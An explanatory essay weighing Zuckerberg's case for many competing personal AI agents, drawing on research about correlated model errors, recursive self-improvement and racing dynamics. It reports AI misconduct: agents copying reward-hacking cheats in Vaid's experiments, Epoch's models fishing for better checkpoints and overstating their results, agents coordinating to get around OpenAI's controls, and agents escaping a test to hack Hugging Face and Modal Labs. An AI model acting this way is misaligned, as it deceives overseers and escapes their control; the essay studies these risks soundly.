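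Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that both studies may exaggerate the problem. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. If everyone in a class gets the same question wrong, they may have copied from each other, or the question may just be hard. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the extra agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

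If every AI misses a dangerous plan, someone relying on one AI to catch another may be no safer if the plan was hard to spot than if the AIs shared a blind spot. But the remedy depends on the reason, since more variety among AIs would help with a shared blind spot, while only better AIs would help with a plan that is hard to spot.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer open-ended prompts and used file-compression software to estimate how similar each pair's answers were. (Two similar texts take up less space when compressed together.) On ten tests, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Variety made a real difference, but even the least similar pairs failed together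 more often than chance would predict.

Models also share errors outside exams. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that code written by twelve models failed the same tests far more often than it would if the failures were independent. It also reports that combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as combining five independent ones would have. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since all forecasters get unexpected events wrong, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

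### What a billion copies are worth

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how many independent opinions a crowd of similar AIs provides. They had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on questions with two possible answers, and used this formula:

Independent forecasters = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The correlation was about 0.70, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6 percent of the time, less often than a single agent working alone (70.2 percent). Mixing Llama with a second family of models raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters from 1.4 to about 2.3.

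As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.70, a billion agents would count as about 1.4 independent ones. The exact number probably won't hold for better models, because the models tested were small and many of the questions were about common misconceptions. But if a billion people have agents built on one model, the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent checks.

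Some of the similarity comes from training methods. Begin and colleagues found that training models on preferred answers, a common step in alignment, made their errors more alike. Distillation is another likely cause. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few frontier models, and Zuckerberg wants them to be free to do this. To check one another, AIs need to be close in strength and fail in different ways. Distillation can help with the first condition by letting weaker labs catch up, but it probably also makes AIs fail in the same ways.

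None of this proves that models share goals. Two models could make the same mistake in chemistry and still respond differently to a chance to cheat.

### Cheating that spreads

AIs that behave well separately may also behave badly together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

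In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Without any persuasion from the cheater, 94 percent of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Even a very good checker may not stop a bad idea from spreading if everyone can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see each cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents cheated anyway.

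Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had accepted the cheat yet, compared with 82 percent if the automatic check had accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30 percent in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent in networks where they posted warnings.

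These results have limits. Every agent in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Agents may have copied the cheat because it was the only code they had seen pass, rather than because the group seemed to approve. The cheating also didn't always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

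One model's behavior gives some support to Zuckerberg's view that several labs with different models would make the balance stronger. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A cheat that spread through one company's agents might therefore stop when it reached another's. But which company's agents are honest may depend on the situation. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

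### Collusion without a conspiracy

The agents in those experiments imitated one another, but AIs might also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal can get in each other's way, agents with different goals can fight, and agents can collude when people want them to compete. Measures against one failure can make another worse. For example, setting agents against each other should make collusion harder, but it gives them more reasons to fight.

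Collusion can happen without a secret agreement. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. If two gas stations let software set their prices, each program may learn that the other matches every cut within minutes, so a cut wins no customers. Drivers pay more, and a prosecutor would find no emails showing that the stations agreed to keep prices high.

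AIs could also be better at conspiring than people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists advantages that agents have, including very fast communication and the possibility that many are copies of one model. A bank robber has to worry that his partner will go to the police, but a copy of a model could predict fairly well what another copy would do by considering what it would do itself. In August 2026 Platformer reported that AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated to get around the company's controls.

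Ordinary competitors don't always keep one another in check. Two factories on the same river may compete fiercely on price, but neither will complain about the other's pollution if both are dumping waste, so somebody has to be responsible for watching the river. A billion personal agents would mostly run errands for their users, so a society that wanted AIs to watch other AIs would probably have to build some for that purpose and decide whom they reported to.

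### Many narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more hopeful version of a world with many AIs. According to Tomašev and colleagues' summary of his 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent. One service might design bridges, another test the designs, and a third work out the cost.

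Dividing work among separate AI services could be safer. A service that designs bridges doesn't need plans for the next ten years or access to anyone's bank account, so it has little to gain from resisting people and few means of doing so. The service that tests the designs has no reason to hide a weak one. People could also inspect the work each time it passed from one service to the next.

Zuckerberg's agents would be nearly the opposite of narrow services. Meta wants each person's agent to work around the clock on their health, career, finances and relationships. Such an agent would be far more useful than an AI that designs bridges, but it would need broad abilities, long-term plans and access to almost everything its user owned. We can therefore learn little about Meta's plan from evidence that a world of narrow services would be safe.

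Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take up Drexler's idea but worry more about how the parts might combine. Suppose a company needs a financial report. One agent divides up the work, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. None of them could have produced the report alone. With enough agents and skills, the network as a whole might be able to do everything a person can, possibly without anyone having planned or noticed it. Developers who tested each agent separately would miss this ability because only the group would have it.

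One proposal has four layers of defense: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for individual agents, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved channels, and people would check what agents produced before it affected the real world. Monitors would look for groups of agents that regularly solved problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters that stayed in unusually close contact.

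This makes Zuckerberg's comparison with the economy more convincing, because real economies depend on auditors, courts and bank inspectors as well as on competition. But it would be hard to combine with personal agents. An agent that orders groceries and answers email has to act in the outside world constantly, and its owner won't want to approve every message. People could perhaps review only the risky actions and leave the rest to AI reviewers, but those reviewers might share the agents' blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The defenses, like the AIs, therefore have to be independent of one another.

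### Would billions of users prove that agents are aligned?

Zuckerberg's argument in Meta's essay could make much of this unnecessary. He reasons that people won't give an agent sensitive tasks unless they trust it, and won't trust it if it acts against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, developers must have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests. He thinks this alignment should be enough to create the balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

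Mass use is a good way to find ordinary faults. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10 million tasks. A lab that ran a million tests would probably miss it. A billion users who each gave their agents ten tasks a day would run into it about a thousand times daily, and some of them would complain.

But users can only judge the results they see. An agent with a hidden aim could keep them happy until it had a good opportunity to pursue it. Training on people's preferences may make the problem worse. Vaid cites research showing that models tend to agree with their users' opinions. People might trust a flattering agent more than one that told them their business plan was bad.

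Users also have little reason to report harm to somebody else. A landlord will be pleased with software that gets him higher rents. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms, which succeed at keeping people's attention but also increase polarization.

An agent may also behave differently around other agents. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments used a model that seldom cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Someone who had used such an agent by itself for a year without catching it cheating would know very little about how it would act among a million others.

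Meta's older products are a useful test of the argument because billions of people adopted them. Casey Newton writes in Platformer that people now tolerate Facebook and Instagram more than they admire them. Meta has been declared a public nuisance in New Mexico because its apps can harm children, and four states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from the company over similar failures. People used these apps because they found them useful or entertaining, or because their friends were already there, so the apps' popularity didn't show that they were good for their users.

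Adoption might therefore show that developers had solved part of the problem, since people would stop using agents that constantly annoyed or cheated them. It would be much weaker evidence about rare, hidden or shared dangers. It would also be evidence only about the agents people had already used, and the next version might be far more capable.

### Control or distribution?

Newton's main objection to the essay is that it treats safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. He takes Zuckerberg's fear seriously and calls the concentration of AI power "terrifying." But after reading that models hacked people and organizations during routine tests, he finds it hard to conclude that labs should improve them faster and immediately give them to more people.

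Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further, telling Chan and Ortutay that governments should help bring about a pause in advanced AI development and that people should build controllable tools instead. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who owns it, and having a billion copies would be no better than having one.

Zuckerberg replies that losing control of an AI would be worst in a lab that has the only powerful system. This is a good answer to people who want one careful project, because one bad AI among ten is probably better than one with no rivals. It is a much weaker answer to Aguirre, who doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence.

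The choice between one project and ten also depends on how likely each is to go wrong. Suppose a single project uses its extra time to reduce its chance of misalignment from 10 percent to 2 percent, while ten hurried labs stay at 10 percent each, including a 1 percent chance of a flaw they all share. The ten labs then have about a 1 percent chance that most of their systems are misaligned, and a 61 percent chance that between one and five are, in which case the good systems would have to contain the bad ones. If an uncontained system is equally disastrous in either case, ten labs are safer only if the good systems succeed more than about 98 percent of the time. If the single project is no more careful than the others and stays at 10 percent, they need to succeed only about 85 percent of the time.

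Nobody knows how often good AIs would succeed against a superintelligent one. There is a small hint from a much easier problem. In the networks of 256 agents, 64 honest agents who posted warnings slowed the spread of cheating but didn't stop it.

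## Can a balance survive AI that improves itself?

Honest agents would find it much harder to contain a dishonest one if it became many times more capable than they were. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zuckerberg raises this problem near the end of Meta's essay, and it may be the hardest one for his theory.

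He imagines an AI that improves its own efficiency until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Running on a fraction of the world's compute, it could outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear."

### A hundredfold gain

Suppose a lab owns a share *s* of the world's compute, and its AI makes that compute *m* times as productive as everyone else's. Then:

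Lab's share of effective capacity = *m* × *s* / (*m* × *s* + 1 − *s*)

With 10 percent of the compute and a hundredfold gain, the lab would have about 92 percent of the world's effective capacity. The four companies that reportedly own more than 70 percent of the compute today would have about 6 percent between them. With the same gain, a lab with 1 percent of the compute would match all the others combined.

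If every rival copied the gain, the first lab's share would fall back to 10 percent. If the gain spread to only half the remaining compute, the lab's share would be about 18 percent. So the danger depends on how far ahead the lab is at any one time, not on how much it improves in total.

The table shows what happens if rivals stay three months behind a leader that has 10 percent of the compute and improves at a steady rate.

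| Time the leader takes to become 100 times as efficient | Its advantage over rivals | Its share of effective capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years | 1.3 times | 13% |
| One year | 3.2 times | 26% |
| Six months | 10 times | 53% |
| Three months | 100 times | 92% |

The first row is close to what has been happening. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. A gain of that size is therefore quite plausible. It needn't upset the balance if everyone gets it at about the same pace, but the same gain in three months could upset it.

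A lab with 92 percent of the effective capacity wouldn't necessarily have 92 percent of the power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. A lab might find thousands of software flaws in a week, but it would need much longer to build an army of drones. Its rivals could catch up in the meantime, unless it used the flaws to break into their data centers and stop them.

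### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, argued for weeks about whether one project could pull away like this. Both expected machines to overtake people eventually, but Yudkowsky thought it could happen suddenly in one place, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across the economy.

Yudkowsky, like Scott Alexander after him, argued from evolution that fairly small changes to a brain can make an enormous difference in power. An AI that could rewrite its own code might make such changes quickly, and each one would make it better at finding the next. He compared this to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. The reaction died out when each fission set off slightly less than one more on average, but it kept growing by itself once the physicists had pulled a control rod out far enough to raise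 that average slightly above one. An unimpressive AI project that crossed a similar threshold might become unstoppable before anyone else could respond.

Hanson looked at economic history instead. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow far faster, but neither had let one village or company take over the world. Britain industrialized first and became very powerful, but other countries copied its machines, hired its engineers and traded with it. Hanson doubted that intelligence had a single secret. He thought it consisted mostly of a huge stock of useful knowledge and tools, which no small team could produce alone. He therefore expected AI developers to buy, sell and copy one another's parts. He thought growth might still become extraordinarily fast, but that many people would share in it.

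If Yudkowsky was right, giving everyone AI beforehand would at most change who crossed the threshold first, and the result would be one superintelligence. If Hanson was right, there would be many by default, and Zuckerberg's comparison with an economy would be apt.

Events since then have mostly supported Hanson. Today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and need huge data centers, and several companies have built similar models by similar methods. But Yudkowsky was arguing about what happens once AI does the research, and AI is only now starting to do that.

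### Will better software keep producing better software?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made Yudkowsky's threshold easier to estimate in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025). They asked what would happen if AI took over all AI software research while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would act like a bigger or faster research staff, but good ideas would get harder to find.

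The result depends on a number they call *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. In a simple version of the model:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though machines are doing all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that a rival follows the same path three months behind.

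| *r* | Time to become 100 times as efficient | Leader's advantage at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 20 months | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 11 months | 7.5 times |

Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in software that *r* could well be above 1. But the data are sparse, and a modest error in *r* is enough to change the prediction of whether the race stays close.

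The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute, so ten times as many researchers can't make ten times as much progress with the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which compute limits progress like this. It uses estimates of OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 and the length of the tasks its models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. In the model, slower growth in compute would slow the growth in task length by the same proportion. However, the similar growth rates don't prove that compute caused the progress, and the number of researchers was also growing.

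Davidson has replied that better researchers could choose better experiments and run them on smaller models. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This is hard to settle from past data because no lab has ever had a hundred times as much research labor without a lot more compute.

This dispute matters for the balance of power as well as the speed of progress. If compute tightly limits progress, a lab with 1 percent of the compute probably can't leap past everybody else, and the owners of the largest data centers keep their advantage. That would prevent a sudden singleton, but it would leave power with a handful of companies.

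### What happened inside the labs in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

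The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if compute isn't growing any faster, new methods have to arrive two or three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor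 has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

If those staff are right, a twelvefold speed-up in labor has only doubled the pace of progress, which suggests that experiments do hold research back, but not that the acceleration will stop. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and her figure of ten depends on her assumption about how much compute matters.

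EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did much better at watching training runs for problems (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent). Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, rather than from better models.

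The median researcher in OpenAI's survey would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests a lab with good agents could keep up with one that had noticeably more compute.

A test by the research group Epoch AI gives a less dramatic picture. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch asked two models to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard to beat was SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

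After Epoch adjusted for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training, the method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one model's notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were.

These findings are compatible, because Epoch tested models working alone, while the labs' researchers choose the ideas and check the results. If AI did 90 percent of the research instantly and people still had to do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Runaway progress would require people to hand nearly all of the work over to AI, and Epoch's models were bad at some of the parts that are hardest to hand over, since a lab can hardly let an AI direct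 its own improvement if the AI inflates its results.

Humans may not keep their edge over AI in ideas for long. The people interviewed for OpenAI's report credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But The Rundown AI reports that they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

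### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI have usually been short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without fully explaining how it worked. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores in mathematics and programming. AISI found that a recent open model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. These examples support Zuckerberg's claim that rivals copy innovations within months.

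But most ways of copying a lab's advances depend on access to its models or research. Rivals can't distill a model that never leaves the lab. A published paper helps, but in Epoch's test, even models that had knowledge of SDPO or were given the full paper failed to match the original result. Rivals can also hire a lab's staff or steal its files, but that is slower or riskier than reading a paper.

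METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The precaution is sensible, but it means the public can't see most of the best evidence about whether one company is pulling ahead.

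Public models can be a poor guide to the pace of progress too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that labs are most dangerous when they keep their best models to themselves. A rival might think it was three months behind when it was actually six. At a hundredfold gain per year, the leader's advantage would then be 10 times instead of about 3.

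### Would Zuckerberg's remedy work?

Zuckerberg's simplest hope is that several labs will develop self-improving AI at about the same time, so that their AIs can check one another. But he sees no good reason to expect those AIs to be benevolent, so he relies on his plan to build enough compute that people can direct the "significant majority" of intelligence toward their own goals.

The proposal confuses compute with intelligence. If 90 percent of the world's compute ran people's agents and 10 percent ran an AI that was 100 times as efficient, people would direct only about 8 percent of the intelligence. For people to direct two-thirds of the intelligence, the self-improving AI could have no more than about half a percent of the compute.

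In a better version of the plan, the lab gives each improvement to everyone's agents as soon as it has one. The agents would then be as efficient as the self-improving AI, and people would direct 90 percent of the intelligence. But if efficiency rose a hundredfold in three months, the self-improving AI would have about 34 percent of effective capacity if everyone's agents were always one month behind, and 92 percent if they were three months behind. Testing a model before release takes time, so a lab could keep the balance only by testing each version very quickly.

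So promising to release improvements quickly would do more to preserve the balance than promising how to divide compute. Zuckerberg favors quick releases, but his remedy for self-improvement is about compute.

He doesn't say who would enforce it. The plan relies on companies "committed to giving people a greater balance of power," and a company without that commitment could ignore it. By his own account, any lab that puts too little into self-improvement will fall behind, so each would have a reason to exceed the limit if it thought others might. A lab with 10 percent of the world's compute could reach half a percent of that compute by diverting one machine in twenty.

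Outsiders can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but they can't tell from either what the chips are computing. Compute that serves people's goals is also hard to separate from compute that improves AI. If a customer asks her personal agent to design a better training method, she is using compute for her own goal and also helping AI improve itself. A lab's own researchers could say the same about their work. An AI that makes training cheaper because its operator told it to may be advancing only the operator's goals, though Zuckerberg says that any AI engaged in self-improvement is by definition advancing its own.

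Inspectors could do better with access to the company's records. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is possible, but METR had the company's permission and still couldn't settle everything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Cotra thought it already had. On November 10 the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI has proposed that labs publish indicators of self-improvement, which would help, but a lab trying to hide a lead would be the least likely to publish honest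 ones.

Governments could make inspections compulsory, but they would also have to act quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. A regulator that took three months to investigate a lab might finish only after the lab had made its hundredfold gain.

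Limiting compute would work best if self-improvement needs a lot of it. Inspectors would then be looking for something large, and a lab that used most of its machines to serve customers would improve more slowly. But in that case, a lab with a small share of compute would be unlikely to overtake everyone even without a limit. If a small share is enough to overtake everyone, the limit would have to be so low that a single violation could defeat it.

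Zuckerberg does say that labs should coordinate if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behavior. But if that AI already had a large lead, the labs might no longer be able to stop it. They could also agree beforehand not to let AI improve itself so quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. It says the decision should depend on whether people can stay in control and on what they choose democratically. Such an agreement would also need inspectors, but they could step in before any lab had a hundredfold advantage.

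## Does competition between AIs serve people or push them aside?

Labs could more easily agree to slow AI self-improvement if they weren't racing one another. But Zuckerberg's theory depends on competition, since he expects rival companies and rival AIs to restrain each other. Competition can hurt people even when nobody is malicious and every AI does what its owner wants. Developers may skip safety work to keep up, and employers and governments may find they can do without people.

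### A model of the race

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

Team's score = capability − safety

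The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which every team values at 0. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with no enmity (*e* = 0) values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with full enmity (*e* = 1) considers it as bad as a disaster.

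Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by being reckless. Under full enmity the runner-up will accept any risk, because it has nothing to lose. The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as it has lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Lower enmity makes the runner-up less desperate, and the general rule is:

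Winner's safety = leader's lead / *e* (but never more than 1)

Bostrom's later example of a developer whose lead is shorter than its safety work makes the same point without the mathematics.

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, *μ* / (*n* × *e*), again capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + *e* × (*n* − 1). The table shows the resulting risk of disaster under full enmity when *μ* is 2, so that capability can count for up to twice as much as precautions.

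| Teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. Knowing where rivals stand also adds danger, because a team just behind the leader can see that a little recklessness would win the race. Enmity between teams raises the risk too, and halving it lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67 percent to 45 percent.

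There are exceptions. An extra team can slightly reduce the risk when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, because the best of several teams is likely to be more capable and so can take more care. Full knowledge can also be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is moderate and skill matters less, because a team that knows it is well ahead can take more care.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because they come from a model in which one team wins everything, safety always slows teams down, and teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Someone like Scott Alexander's hypothetical Dr. Amoral, who doesn't believe in the danger at all, would make things worse.

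Zuckerberg wants several labs at about the same level, which in this model leaves the least room for safety. His best reply is that he doesn't want a race with a single prize. If superintelligence is widely shared, coming second isn't a disaster, so enmity should be low and nobody needs to take desperate risks. But labs would have to believe this while racing, and Zuckerberg gives them reasons to doubt it. He writes in Meta's essay that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that a lab could conceivably use self-improving AI to overpower everyone else combined.

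### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, some people in the AI race began asking for help to slow it down. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. The prisoner's dilemma in the article's title is the kind of coordination problem that Bostrom saw in arms races.

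On July 28, AI company employees, including some who worked for Zuckerberg, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Willison puts the number of signers at 1,324, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The request was modest, since the tools would be there in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

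Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

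Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of that time about the problems of stronger ones, whereas today's models often go wrong in ways researchers can learn from.

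His rivals agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," Altman endorsed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise assume they wanted rules that protected them from competitors.

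Sacks's challenge is fair, but the racing model shows why a lab might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. A lab that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. An agreement would avoid this, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But President Trump was resisting a slowdown.

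An agreement also needs inspectors, who would reveal more about each lab's progress. In the model, that knowledge raises the risk, but only because the teams cannot make binding promises. Once they can, each team needs to know that the others are keeping their promises.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping AI development altogether as neither possible nor desirable. But he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

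### How much does a month matter?

Zuckerberg didn't join the calls for pacing. He had warned in August that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, sees his September response as another attempt to keep Meta from being held back while it catches up.

On China, though, he and Amodei reason in much the same way. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. The model's rule for teams applies here to countries. If American labs are five months ahead, each can spend a month on safety and still be four months ahead, but if they are three weeks ahead, spending that month would put them behind. Zuckerberg accepts that more time may be safer when the lead is longer than a few months, so part of the disagreement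 is about how long the lead is. The gap of four to seven months that AISI found in cybersecurity would leave some time for safety work, at least if no Chinese lab was hiding a better model.

Delaying a release by a month also needn't delay progress by a month, because a lab can train its next model while evaluators test the last one. The lab would lose some revenue and user feedback, and the public would have to wait longer for the model.

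*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear set on reaching superintelligence first, and that American talk of winning could provoke a race. A race would bring three dangers: a rival might overtake the United States, fear of falling behind might start a war, and both countries might lose control of the AI. But according to Berkowitz, nobody in China seems to be planning a slowdown either.

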